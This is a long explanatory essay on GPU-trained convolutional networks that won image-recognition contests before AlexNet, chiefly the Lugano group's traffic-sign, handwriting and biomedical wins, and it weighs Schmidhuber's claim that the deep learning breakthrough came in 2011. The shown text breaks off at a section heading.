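# GPU convolutional networks that won contests before AlexNet, and whether the deep learning breakthrough was inevitable

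## Convolutional networks, graphics cards and image contests before 2011

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that learns to recognise images by sliding small filters over them. In autumn 2012 AlexNet, a CNN that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Many histories date the boom in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, from that win. The Toronto group trained AlexNet on graphics cards (GPUs), but Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, had won an image recognition contest with a GPU-trained CNN a year before AlexNet's win. Few people outside the field noticed. Raschka gives AlexNet as the standard answer in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* and then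 corrects it.

If two groups won image contests with GPU convolutional networks about a year apart, perhaps a third would have soon followed, and the deep learning breakthrough was bound to come at about that time whoever made it. Judging that idea requires some knowledge of how these networks work and what had held them back.

### How a convolutional network works

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. In a plain network every unit connects to every unit in the layer below. This is wasteful for images because the network has to learn about edges separately in the top left corner and the bottom right. A CNN connects each unit to a small patch of the image and gives the units at all positions the same small set of weights,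 called a filter.

In a simple example, an image of 5 by 5 pixels is dark (0) in the first three columns and bright (9) in the last two. A filter of 2 by 2 weights has −1 and 1 in the top row and zeros below. Uetz and Behnke (2009) used this filter as one of their edge detectors in *Large-scale Object Recognition with CUDA-accelerated Hierarchical Neural Networks*. At each position, the program multiplies every weight by the pixel under it and adds the results. Over the dark area the sum is −1×0 + 1×0 = 0, and over the bright area it is −1×9 + 1×9 = 0. Where the filter straddles the boundary, the sum is −1×0 + 1×9 = 9. The filter fits into 4 by 4 positions, so the output is a 4-by-4 grid, called a feature map, with a column of nines along the edge and zeros elsewhere.

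Max-pooling then cuts the feature map into blocks of 2 by 2 and keeps only the largest number in each. All rows of this image are alike, so one row is enough to follow the arithmetic, here with the edge in its original place and then one pixel further right:

| Position of the edge | Row of the image | Row of the feature map | Row after max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the third pixel | 0 0 0 9 9 | 0 0 9 0 | 0 9 |
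| After the fourth pixel | 0 0 0 0 9 | 0 0 0 9 | 0 9 |

The pooled rows are identical, so later layers receive the same signal even though the edge has moved. Pooling tolerates only some shifts, because an edge one pixel further left would have fallen into the neighbouring block.

A real convolutional layer has many filters, and each of its feature maps draws on several maps in the layer below. Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig (2010), in *Performance and Scalability of GPU-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the general rule in a form that, for a filter moving one pixel at a time, comes to

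yₙ(x, y) = f( bₙ + Σₘ Σᵢⱼ wₘₙ(i, j) · yₘ(x + i, y + j) )

Here yₘ is a map in the layer below, wₘₙ is the filter linking it to map n, bₙ is an adjustable constant, and f is the non-linear function. Layers stacked in this way can combine edges into corners and corners into larger shapes. The network ends with one or more plain fully connected layers, the last of which has one unit per category. The category whose unit has the highest value is the network's answer. Because the connections share weights, the small digit-reading CNN that Strigl and colleagues timed has 331,114 connections but only 51,046 adjustable numbers.

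Uetz and Behnke wrote their edge detectors by hand. A CNN starts with random filters and learns useful ones through backpropagation in training. The program runs a labelled image through the network and measures the error E in the output. For each weight w, it then calculates the slope ∂E/∂w, which is the rate at which the error changes as w increases. It starts with the last layer and works backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to get each layer's slopes from those of the layer after it. A filter weight is used at many positions in the image, so its slope is the sum of the slopes at all of them. The program then moves every weight a small step against its slope, from w to w − η·∂E/∂w, where η sets the step size, and takes the next image. Over thousands or millions of these steps, the random filters become edge detectors and other filters that reduce the error.

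All these parts were old by 2011. Kunihiko Fukushima built the first multilayer CNN in 1979, according to Durham University's *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI* (2024). Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked with Cireşan in Lugano and is a party to the later dispute over credit, traces the combination of convolution, shared weights and backpropagation to Alex Waibel's speech networks of 1987. Yann LeCun's team trained a CNN to read handwritten postal codes in 1989, and by the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's technology to process cheques. Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* credits Weng (1992) with replacing Fukushima's averaging with max-pooling.

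### Why graphics cards suit the arithmetic

No entry in a feature map depends on any other entry in the same map. A conventional processor (CPU) with a few cores computes them more or less in turn, whereas a GPU, designed to compute the colours of many pixels at once, can compute hundreds together. Strigl and colleagues listed the specifications of their machine, which cost about €900 in autumn 2009. Its GeForce GTX 275 card had a theoretical peak of about 1,011 billion operations a second, against 90 billion for its Intel processor, and moved data between chip and memory about six times as fast. Few programs come near that peak, because the card reaches it only when all its processors are multiplying and adding at the same time.

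Until 2006, programmers who wanted to use a graphics card's power for other calculations had to express them as drawing operations. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, stored the weights as one image texture and the inputs as another, then told the card to draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. The "colour" of each pixel was one sum of weights times inputs. In 2006 the chip maker Nvidia announced CUDA, an extension of the programming language C that lets a programmer write ordinary code and run it in thousands of parallel threads. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had weather simulation and oil exploration in mind rather than neural networks specifically.

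### Training on GPUs from 2004 to 2010

Oh and Jung reported a twentyfold speed-up for running a trained network that located text in images. They did not train on the card, and creating the textures took almost nine tenths of the GPU's time. A year later, in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) trained a plain two-layer network for handwritten digits on a card, at up to 3.3 times the speed of their CPU code. The link between the card and the rest of the computer was so slow that the method helped only above about 300 hidden units. One of their two cards also had too low a precision to accumulate the tiny weight changes of training, and its error rate was about double. The researchers expected the advantage to grow with every new generation of cards, since GPUs were improving faster than CPUs.

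The first CNN on a GPU came from the same circle. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, copied the image patches into one large matrix, so that a single matrix multiplication could compute a whole convolutional layer. On a GPU, this ran 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than ordinary code. The same rearrangement on a CPU with a good mathematics library ran 2.4 to 3.0 times faster, so the GPU added perhaps a third more speed. Strigl and colleagues pointed out that the program handled only one network design. It also still relied on the old graphics commands.

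CUDA made larger speedups possible. At Stanford, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained networks on unlabelled images 12 to 72 times faster than on a dual-core CPU. Their largest single layer, with 45 million weights, processed a million examples in 29 minutes instead of more than a day. Moving data was still the bottleneck. When they multiplied two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, the transfer took 99.5% of the time. They therefore kept all the weights on the card permanently and sent examples over in large batches. These networks were not CNNs. When they tried networks whose units look at local patches, as a CNN's do, the speedup fell to about tenfold, because the card handles many small matrices less efficiently than a few big ones.

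Two projects at the University of Bonn came closer to what the Lugano group would do. Uetz and Behnke assembled 50,000 natural photographs, half showing objects from 12 classes and half showing random clutter, and trained a five-layer network on 40,000 of them. The graphics card processed about 570 images a second, up to 82 times faster than a single CPU core running untuned code. Each unit was connected to a small patch, but the units did not share weights, so strictly this was not a CNN either. The network misclassified 16.3% of the test photographs. Because the dataset was new, no other method had been scored on it, and the result could not attract much attention.

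In December 2009 Scherer and Behnke (2009) reported a convolutional version in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*. One large network took 34 milliseconds per image on the graphics card and 3,752 on the CPU, and across networks the card was 95 to 115 times faster. Memory was now the constraint, because the card could hold only a few dozen images at a time with their intermediate results. Scherer and Behnke merged convolution and pooling into one step to save space. But their CNN misclassified 8.6% of test images in a standard set of toy photographs, while Uetz and Behnke's network had misclassified only 2.9%.

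Strigl and colleagues, in Innsbruck, measured a smaller gain of 2 to 24 times. Much of the difference between their figure and Bonn's comes from the CPU code used for comparison. Their largest test network ran 24 times faster than plain CPU code but only 8 times faster than code that used Intel's optimised libraries, and the smallest networks gained only about twofold. A speed-up of 80 or 100 over a single untuned core therefore overstates how much the card would have helped someone who would otherwise have programmed the CPU well. In the Innsbruck tests the speed-up also grew with the size of the input, so graphics cards offered most to people who wanted much bigger networks than anybody was then using.

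Raschka, following the Lugano paper, describes these earlier GPU programs as hard-coded and inflexible, unable, for example, to update the weights after each image. That seems unfair to Strigl and colleagues, who wrote their library for arbitrary CNNs, published the code, and updated the weights after every image in their benchmarks. But they had not fully trained a large network on a difficult problem. Their timing runs used 1,000 handwritten digits.

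### What most researchers were doing instead

Image recognition in these years usually had two separate stages. Researchers designed by hand a procedure that turned an image into a list of features, such as the directions of edges in each region. They then gave the features to a general-purpose classifier, most often a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that separates the examples of two classes by the widest margin. Only the classifier learned from data, so training could not recover anything important that the features missed. SVMs had an elegant theory behind them and won the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011. Understanding AI, whose author was a graduate student at Princeton in 2008, recalls that neural networks had become a backwater by then. Uetz and Behnke noted a weakness of SVMs that would matter later: the optimisation involved in training them can severely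 limit the number of training images.

Many people who still worked on neural networks doubted that backpropagation alone could train a deep one. Backpropagation computes the gradient for an early layer by multiplying factors from every layer above it. Each factor includes the slope of the layer's activation function, which is at most 1/4 for the S-shaped logistic function then common. Over five layers, these slopes shrink the gradient to about a thousandth of its size or less, so the early layers hardly learn unless large weights compensate. Scherer and Behnke took it as established that randomly initialised networks with more than three hidden layers often converge slowly and settle on poor solutions.

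Unsupervised pre-training was the accepted solution. In 2006, Hinton and colleagues had proposed building a network one layer at a time from unlabelled data, with each layer learning to model the output of the one below. The finished stack could then serve as the starting point for ordinary training with labels. The method also appealed because unlabelled images were plentiful and labelled ones were expensive. Raina and colleagues therefore used their GPU for unsupervised learning.

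There was already some evidence that pre-training was unnecessary. Uetz and Behnke used what they called "plain-vanilla" backpropagation from random weights, with no pre-training, and their error on the photographs of toys was, to their knowledge, the lowest anyone had reported. They still listed pre-training among their plans. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that it was unnecessary in 2010, when a plain deep network trained on a GPU set a record on handwritten digits. In his *Critique*, Schmidhuber interprets that result as a sign that better use of hardware mattered more than better algorithms.

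### Three questions about timing

The claim that the breakthrough "would have happened anyway" can mean that the counterfactual delay was short or that the result was near-inevitable. Counterfactual delay is how much later a result would have come without the people who got it first. For AlexNet, it is the time until another team would have produced a comparable result. A result is near-inevitable by a given date if it would probably have happened by then under most changes to who did what. This is a stronger condition than a short delay, because if every competing team depended on the same dataset or make of graphics card, removing one team might delay the result by a few months, while removing the dataset might delay it by several years.

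A result is predictable if a well-informed person could have assigned it a high probability beforehand. It is near-inevitable that a light bulb in the hallway of a block of flats will burn out within ten years, but nobody can say in which week. When it does, the neighbour who replaces it may save the others only a day in the dark, because someone else would have replaced it the next evening. The counterfactual delay is then one day, even though the date was unpredictable.

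## How the Lugano networks worked and what they won

How long the deep learning breakthrough would have been delayed without AlexNet depends partly on how far the Lugano group had already got. In 2011 and 2012, the group's GPU-trained CNNs won four image contests, one of which had two stages. Schmidhuber later named this family of networks DanNet, after Dan Cireşan. The group's first success with GPUs, in 2010, did not use convolution.

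### A plain network for handwritten digits

Since 1998, researchers had compared their methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. By 2010 the best results came from elaborate systems, some with unsupervised pre-training and some that combined neural networks with SVMs. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) went back to plain fully connected networks and trained them by ordinary backpropagation from random weights. They wondered whether deep networks of this kind only needed more training time, which could mean weeks or months on an ordinary processor.

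Their best network had five hidden layers, tapering from 2,500 units to 500, and 12.11 million weights. That is about 200 weights for every training image, so the network could have memorised the training digits without learning to recognise new ones. To prevent this, the program distorted every digit afresh at the start of each epoch (a full pass through the training set), so exactly the same image hardly ever appeared twice. It rotated or sheared the image, stretched it, and added a smooth random warp that imitates an unsteady hand. Ones and sevens look alike, so it tilted them by at most 7.5 degrees and other digits by up to 15.

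A GTX 280 graphics card ran the training steps about 40 times faster than the computer's processor. The best network still took 114.5 hours to train, which would have been about half a year on the processor.

It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error of 0.35%. The best published error rates before then were 0.39%, with pre-training, and 0.40%, from a CNN. The difference of four or five digits could easily be luck, though Cireşan and colleagues call their result significantly better. More importantly, a deep network trained from scratch had at least equalled a system with pre-training. Depth alone does not explain the result, since a network with nine hidden layers and 8.86 million weights had a higher error of 0.44%.

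The activation function may have helped. The group used y = 1.7159 tanh(0.6666a), an S-shaped curve that LeCun and colleagues had used in 1998. Its slope at the centre is 1.7159 × 0.6666, or about 1.14, so unlike a logistic unit, a unit operating near the centre does not shrink the gradient.

### The convolutional network of 2011

By January 2011 the group had a GPU program for CNNs, which Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) described in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*. The conference version is *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*. The networks alternate convolution with max-pooling, keep the tanh activation function and the random distortions, and end in fully connected layers. The program adjusts the weights after each image.

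Cireşan and colleagues gave each unit in a feature map its own thread on the GPU. The forward pass is easy to run this way because all the units in a map use the same weights, so their threads can read them together. The backward pass is harder because each unit feeds many units in the layer above, and its error signal is a weighted sum of theirs. If every upper unit added its contribution to the units below, many threads would have to wait to write to the same number. The team instead had each lower unit's thread work out which upper units it fed and collect their signals, so no two threads write to the same place. For example, with a filter five pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time, the unit at position 10 along a row feeds positions 6 to 10 in the map above. Its thread reads those five values, multiplies each by the matching weight and adds them up.

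The networks updated their weights after every image, so the GPU processed only one image at a time, and small networks could not use its full capacity. The GPU code was therefore just over 10 times faster than compiler-optimised CPU code for small networks, but more than 60 times faster for the largest. One training epoch of a large network took 35 minutes on the GPU and more than 35 hours on the CPU.

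Part of the speed gain came from Nvidia's newer cards. The group used two GTX 480s and two GTX 580s, whose new cache (a small, fast memory) automatically holds recently used data. Switching from a GTX 285 to a GTX 480 made the program two to three times faster and spared the programmers much of the laborious memory management that earlier cards had required.

Cireşan and colleagues tested the program on three standard collections. On MNIST, the best CNN had seven hidden layers and an error rate of 0.35%, the same as the plain network of 2010. A CNN with only two hidden layers had an error rate of 1.02%. The deeper networks also needed fewer epochs to reach a given error rate, although each epoch took longer.

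NORB is a set of stereo pairs of toy photographs in five categories, used here in a version with cluttered backgrounds. Uetz and Behnke's network from Bonn held the record on it, with an error rate of 2.87%. The Lugano CNNs lowered this to 2.53%, but only with a layer of fixed, hand-chosen filters that pick out contrast. Without that layer, their average error was 4.71%, well above Bonn's. This reliance on fixed filters fits poorly with the summary of their report, where Cireşan and colleagues describe their feature extractors as learned and not "pre-wired". They add that NORB was the only dataset on which such filters helped much.

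The 2.53% error is an average over 100 networks with different random starting weights. Their individual errors ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%. At about five epochs each, the 100 runs amount to 12 days of computing on one card, or two years on the processor. The card therefore let the group measure how much the error depended on the starting weights, as well as train bigger networks.

CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three, contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The network's error was 19.51%, against 20.40% for the best earlier method. Randomly shifting the training images by up to 5% cut the error from 28.87% to 20.26%, a far larger effect than any change to the network. Max-pooling absorbs only some shifts, so the network had to learn to tolerate the rest from examples. Increasing the number of maps per layer from 100 to 300 lowered the error by less than another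 percentage point, and going to 400 did not lower it further.

### The traffic-sign network, layer by layer

The network that the group entered in the traffic-sign final of August 2011 is small enough to count by hand. The organisers, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, in *Man vs. Computer*, give the size of each layer. The input is a colour image of 48 by 48 pixels, stored as three maps for red, green and blue. A filter 7 pixels wide fits into 48 − 7 + 1 = 42 positions along each side, so the first feature maps measure 42 by 42. Each map needs 7 × 7 weights for each of the three colours, plus one adjustable constant, which makes 148. A hundred maps need 14,800. The other layers follow in the same way, if every map draws on all the maps below it:

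| Layer | Output | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 maps of 48 × 48 | 0 |
| Convolution, 7 × 7 filters | 100 maps of 42 × 42 | 14,800 |
| Max-pooling, 2 × 2 | 100 maps of 21 × 21 | 0 |
| Convolution, 4 × 4 filters | 150 maps of 18 × 18 | 240,150 |
| Max-pooling, 2 × 2 | 150 maps of 9 × 9 | 0 |
| Convolution, 4 × 4 filters | 250 maps of 6 × 6 | 600,250 |
| Max-pooling, 2 × 2 | 250 maps of 3 × 3 | 0 |
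| Fully connected | 300 units | 675,300 |
| Fully connected | 43 units, one per type of sign | 12,943 |
| Total | | 1,543,443 |

The total of about 1.5 million is an upper limit, because the program also allowed sparser connections between maps, which the group's MNIST networks used.

The CNN has an eighth as many weights as the plain digit network of 2010, but it does about ten times as much arithmetic because it reuses each filter at every position. One image takes about 126 million multiplications, more than 60% of them in the second convolutional layer. The layer of 300 units holds 44% of the weights but does only about half a percent of the multiplications. Convolution therefore suits a card that calculates quickly but fetches data slowly, because each weight it fetches is used in many multiplications.

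### Committees

Two networks that start from different random weights make somewhat different mistakes, so averaging their outputs tends to work better than using either alone. The group first tried this with its plain digit networks, and the error fell from 0.35% to 0.31% (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*).

Each CNN's outputs add up to one, so the program can treat them as probabilities and average them. Suppose two networks give a sign 55% for "30" and 45% for "80", while a third gives 5% and 95%. A majority vote would choose "30", but the average gives "80" about 62%, because the third network puts "80" ahead by 90 points while the other two each put "30" ahead by only 10.

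In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) made the committee members differ further by preparing the images in several ways. For MNIST, they rescaled the digits to six widths and trained five networks on each width and five on the originals. The 35 networks averaged 0.44% errors individually, and the committee made 0.23%. A single network trained on all seven versions at once did worse, at 0.52%, so the improvement did not come from more varied data. On CIFAR-10, eight networks averaged 17.42% errors individually, and the committee made 11.21%. The best earlier result from outside the group was 18.50%.

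For traffic signs, the group trained five networks on the original images and five on each of four versions with adjusted contrast, 25 in all. Stallkamp and colleagues report that training took about two hours per network and 50 hours for the committee. Cireşan and colleagues report 37 hours on four cards, which is about three times as much card time. By either account, training the committee took about two days or less on hardware made for video games. Once trained, it could classify 87 images a second on one card.

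### The online traffic-sign stage, January 2011

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) was a contest to identify the type of traffic sign in a photograph. The photographs were already cropped, so entrants did not have to find the sign in the street scene. The organisers, in Bochum and Copenhagen, drove around Germany for about ten hours with a video camera. They kept 43 types of sign and 30 frames of each physical sign, from distant and blurry to close, which gave them more than 50,000 images of over 1,700 signs.

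More than 20 teams took part in the first stage, which ran online. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues report in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* that IDSIA came first with 98.98% correct. Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun of New York University came second with 98.97%, also with a CNN. The difference is one or two images in a test set of about 12,500. The best entry without a neural network, an SVM from Leuven, reached 97.88%.

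IDSIA's winning entry in this stage averaged a CNN with a small plain network, whose inputs were hand-designed edge features called histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). Averaging improved the result only slightly, but IDSIA's lead was also slight, so the hand-designed features may have decided first place. Sermanet and LeCun's network used raw pixels as input.

At first, teams could submit as often as they liked and see their score each time, so a few adjusted their programs to the test set until the organisers imposed a limit. The organisers also could not rule out that somebody had labelled the test images by hand during the three days allowed, which was partly why they planned the final with new images.

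In a March 2012 announcement, *Fast Deep Neural Nets Excel in Visual Pattern Recognition Competitions*, Schmidhuber dates this stage to January 2011 and claims first and second place. The organisers ranked New York second. The two accounts may be compatible, because the organisers listed only the characteristic methods of the four best teams, and a second Lugano submission could have ranked between Lugano's best entry and New York's.

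### Chinese characters

The next win came in a Chinese handwriting recognition contest held with the document-analysis conference ICDAR 2011. Its four tasks were to recognise single characters and running text, each from scanned images ("offline") and from recorded pen movements ("online"). Eight groups submitted 25 systems, which the organisers scored on unpublished test data (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2011, *ICDAR 2011 Chinese handwriting recognition competition*).

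IDSIA won the task for single offline characters, with 92.18% correct. Zhang, Bengio and Liu (2016) confirm the win, and Cheng-Lin Liu was one of the contest's organisers. Zhang and colleagues recall that entrants to the same series a year earlier had all used traditional methods. The best score for online characters was higher, at 95.77%, but neither they nor Schmidhuber, in his own list, credits IDSIA with winning that task.

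The task was difficult because it had so many classes. Cireşan and colleagues later described training on the organisers' released database, which had 3,755 different characters and 938,679 training images. Running these images forward through the network once would have taken 27 hours on a normal processor, and full training would have taken more than a year. On the graphics card, one training epoch took 3.4 hours. Their error on the public part of the database was 6.5%, compared with 10.01% for the best earlier method. In the contest, which used unpublished data, the winning system's error was 7.82%.

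### The traffic-sign final and the comparison with people

The final took place in August 2011 at IJCNN, a neural-network conference in San Jose, on 12,630 new images. IDSIA dropped the plain networks and the HOG features and entered its committee of 25 CNNs. Stallkamp and colleagues give these results for the final, here with the percentages converted into numbers of mistakes:

| Entrant | Correct | Mistakes in 12,630 images |
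|---|---|---|
| IDSIA, committee of CNNs | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best individual person | 99.22% | about 99 |
| Average of 32 people | 98.84% | about 147 |
| Sermanet and LeCun, CNN | 98.31% | about 213 |
| Random forest on HOG features | 96.14% | about 488 |
| Simple linear classifier on HOG features | 95.68% | about 546 |

The gap between Lugano and New York had grown from one or two images to about 145. Some of it must be due to the committee, since Sermanet and LeCun entered a single design. Averaging had cut the Lugano group's errors by about a third on CIFAR-10 and about half on MNIST. If it did the same here, one Lugano network would have had an error rate of 0.8 to 1%, still clearly lower than New York's 1.69%.

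Cireşan and colleagues wrote that their method outperforms humans "by a factor of two", and Schmidhuber repeated the claim in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). The claim compares the committee with the average of 32 people. Each person classified about 400 of the test images by clicking one of 43 buttons, and only one person saw each image. The people misclassified 1.16% of the images and the committee misclassified 0.54%, a ratio of 2.1.

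The organisers did not consider that average the best measure of human ability, because some people received harder images and some were better at the task. They gave eight people the same 500 images, picked the one who did best, and had this person classify the entire test set over several sessions. This person misclassified 0.78% of the images, about 1.4 times the committee's error rate. The permanent leaderboard on the GTSRB website lists only the human average, which may be partly why people still cite the factor of two. A later CNN on the same leaderboard has reached 99.71% accuracy.

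Stallkamp and colleagues concluded that the committee was significantly better than the best person (p = 0.014). They used McNemar's test, which takes the images that only one of the two classified correctly and calculates how often chance alone would split them so unevenly. But the test assumes that each image is independent evidence, and the 12,630 images show only 421 physical signs, with 30 images of each. One sign, a right-of-way diamond so overexposed that its yellow centre had nearly vanished, caused more than 15% of the committee's mistakes. Because mistakes cluster in this way, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The test also compared the committee with only one person, chosen from eight.

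The best person and the committee made different kinds of mistakes. More than 70% of the person's errors were on speed limits, mostly in images too coarse to tell one digit from another. The person got every blue mandatory sign right, and every sign with a unique shape, such as the stop sign. The committee did better on speed limits, with 99.47% correct against the person's 98.32%, but worse on the unique signs. The person made no mistakes on images larger than 45 pixels, whereas the programs' accuracy fell again on the largest images, perhaps because signs close to a moving car blur.

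The committee was probably slightly better than a good human at labelling small, poor-quality, cropped photographs of German traffic signs, which was remarkable for 2011. This does not show superhuman vision in traffic, where a driver sees a sign in context and from several distances. The organisers noted that their set-up was unfamiliar to the test subjects and unlike real driving.

Sermanet and LeCun's program also beat the human average in the online stage, scoring 98.97% against 98.81%, so the Lugano network was not the only "superhuman" entry. The organisers then called the programs "comparable" to people and blamed some human errors on their own test program, which jumped to the next image after each click, so a double-click could count as a wrong answer.

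Publications disagree on several figures for these stages, though none of the discrepancies changes the ranking. The organisers' table for the online stage lists humans at 99.81% but ranks them below 98.97%, so the figure is a misprint for 98.81%. The 1.19% human error that Schmidhuber gives in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) matches this first stage, not the final. His announcement of March 2012 gives the committee's error in the final as 0.56%, while the organisers give 0.54%. Cireşan and colleagues also give 0.54%, and agree on 68 mistakes, but they report 26,640 training and 12,569 test images. These add up to the full training set for the final, to within one image, so they are probably the sizes from the online stage.

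### Neuron membranes

The two contests of 2012 required more than one label per image. The first, held with the biomedical imaging conference ISBI, was about mapping the brain's wiring. To trace neurons through electron microscope images, researchers must mark the membranes between cells and ignore similar-looking structures inside them. Reconstructing one cube of mouse retina 0.1 mm across had taken people 20,000 hours.

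*Crowdsourcing the creation of image segmentation algorithms for connectomics* (Arganda-Carreras, Turaga and colleagues, 2015) describes the contest, which used images of the nerve cord of a fruit-fly larva, 30 for training and 30 for testing, each 512 by 512 pixels. There were very few images, but an expert had drawn the cell boundaries on all of them, which gave nearly 8 million labelled training pixels. The contest opened in October 2011 and had attracted no entries by 11 January, so the organisers postponed the deadline to 1 March. By then 13 teams had submitted 86 entries, and six teams had held the lead. IDSIA, which had never worked with such images, took first place on 24 February.

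The score measured whether a program separated the right cells. It is based on two probabilities. The first is the probability that the program groups together two random pixels from the same cell. The second is the probability that two random pixels the program groups together belong to the same cell. The score is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. If an image shows one cell and the program draws a false boundary down the middle, the two probabilities are 0.5 and 1, and the score is 0.67, even though only a thin line of pixels is wrong.

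IDSIA's official score was 0.944, ahead of 0.929 and 0.927 for the next two teams but well short of two human experts, who scored 0.997 and 0.971 against a consensus of their own annotations. Schmidhuber announced a win "on all three evaluation metrics by a large margin", with a "superhuman pixel error rate". Pixel error is the share of wrongly labelled pixels. Arganda-Carreras and colleagues consider it inadequate, because a one-pixel gap in a membrane can merge two neurons and hardly affect it.

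IDSIA's winning margin was also less secure than it looked. The organisers later found that their score penalised teams for drawing thick boundaries, though thickness doesn't matter for tracing neurons. When they thinned all boundaries to the same width, IDSIA's score rose to 0.978 and those of the two runners-up to 0.973 and 0.968. On another measure, based on information theory, IDSIA led a team from Utah by only 0.968 to 0.967.

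Even so, Arganda-Carreras and colleagues think the result may have been the turning point for their field. Another group had published a CNN for such images in 2007 and had met with scepticism, but by 2014 CNNs were the dominant approach. Four members of the Lugano team co-authored the Arganda-Carreras report, although the organisers designed the scoring and wrote the text.

### Dividing cells

The last of the four contests was part of ICPR 2012, a pattern recognition conference. Pathologists judge how aggressive a breast tumour is partly by counting dividing cells (cells in mitosis) by eye under a microscope. The 14 teams had to find these cells automatically. The data consisted of 50 images from the biopsies of five patients. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Based Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histopathology Images Using Faster R-CNN*, the 35 training images contained 226 dividing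 cells and the 15 test images contained 101.

A few hundred examples would normally be far too few to train a deep network. According to the abstract of *Mitosis detection in breast cancer histology images with deep neural networks* (2013), the Lugano group got round this by having its CNN classify one pixel at a time, using the small patch of image around that pixel as input. Every pixel thus became a training example. The 35 images, each about 2,084 by 2,084 pixels, supplied some 150 million examples, though only a tiny fraction showed dividing cells and neighbouring patches were nearly identical. At test time, the program ran the network over the whole image and then tidied up the resulting map of probable dividing cells.

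*Deep Learning for Semantic Segmentation vs. Classification in Computational Pathology* gives IDSIA's winning F-score as 0.782. The F-score combines the share of dividing cells that a program finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A program that found 79 of the 101 cells and raised 22 false alarms would get the same score. The group's abstract describes its lead as "a significant margin". But with only 101 cells to find, a handful of detections could shift the score by several hundredths. The five patients also gave little idea of how much tissue and staining vary between people, so the organisers of a follow-up contest in 2013 used 23 patients.

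## The view that the breakthrough came in Lugano in 2011

Schmidhuber argues that the breakthrough usually credited to AlexNet happened more than a year earlier, in his own group. If he is right, there is little need to ask whether someone else would have produced AlexNet's result, because his group had already done so.

### Schmidhuber's case

Schmidhuber made the case most fully in *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution* (2021), a web page for the tenth anniversary of the Lugano network. By 1 February 2011, when Cireşan and colleagues posted their report, the group had a program that trained deep CNNs up to 60 times faster on a graphics card than on a CPU. From then until the autumn of 2012, DanNet "won every contest it entered". Schmidhuber lists four wins, dated 15 May and 6 August 2011 and 1 March and 10 September 2012, all before the ImageNet contest deadline of 30 September 2012.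 The group also presented its work in mid-2012 at CVPR, which he calls the leading computer vision conference, so the researchers whom AlexNet later impressed had already had a chance to see a similar network.

The argument rests on Schmidhuber's view that "the only really important CNN-related task" in 2011 was to make the training of known networks much faster with GPUs. CNNs, backpropagation and max-pooling were all at least 18 years old by then. AlexNet also used a simpler activation function and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Schmidhuber grants that both helped but considers neither necessary for winning vision contests, and Lugano won four without them. On this view, Lugano had already solved the main problem when Toronto applied the solution to a bigger dataset.

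The size of the wins also helps his case. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) lists the reduction in errors relative to the runner-up as 68.0% for the traffic-sign final and 41.4% for AlexNet. The traffic-sign runner-up was also a CNN, and the Lugano committee made 86% fewer errors than the best entry that was not a neural network. But most entrants could already read cropped traffic signs well, so the 68% amounts to about 145 images out of 12,630. In the ImageNet contest, the runner-up was wrong on about a quarter of the images, and AlexNet lowered the error by 11 percentage points. Computer vision researchers had more reason to care about AlexNet's result, even though its relative improvement was smaller.

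Schmidhuber concedes that writing this history seems "to imply a conflict of interest", but considers it his duty because he seems to know more about the subject than others do. He leaves it to future historians to correct any bias. He makes several claims of priority and one about what caused the later boom, and some of these claims are much better supported than others.

### The first deep and fast CNN on a GPU

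Chellapilla and colleagues trained a CNN on a GPU in 2006, before the Lugano group did, and Schmidhuber does not say otherwise. On the anniversary page he claims only that DanNet was "much deeper and faster" than the 2006 GPU networks, with a speed-up of 60 times compared with their 4.

The 2006 program is a weak comparison because Bonn and Innsbruck had newer programs, and Scherer and Behnke in Bonn had reported a larger speed-up than Lugano's, though measured against different processor code. Lugano had a clearer advantage in accuracy, as its best CNNs made less than a third as many errors as Scherer and Behnke's on the cluttered toy photographs. "First deep and fast" has no precise definition, but Lugano does seem to have been first to set records on standard tests with a GPU-trained CNN and then win contests with one.

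Cireşan made narrower claims in his papers at the time than Schmidhuber made later. The February 2011 abstract presents "a fast, fully parameterizable GPU implementation" of CNNs and reports its results on three standard datasets, without claiming a revolution. That date also applies only to the program and the single networks, since the committee of 25 CNNs that won the traffic-sign final came later that year.

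### The first "pure" CNN to win a vision contest

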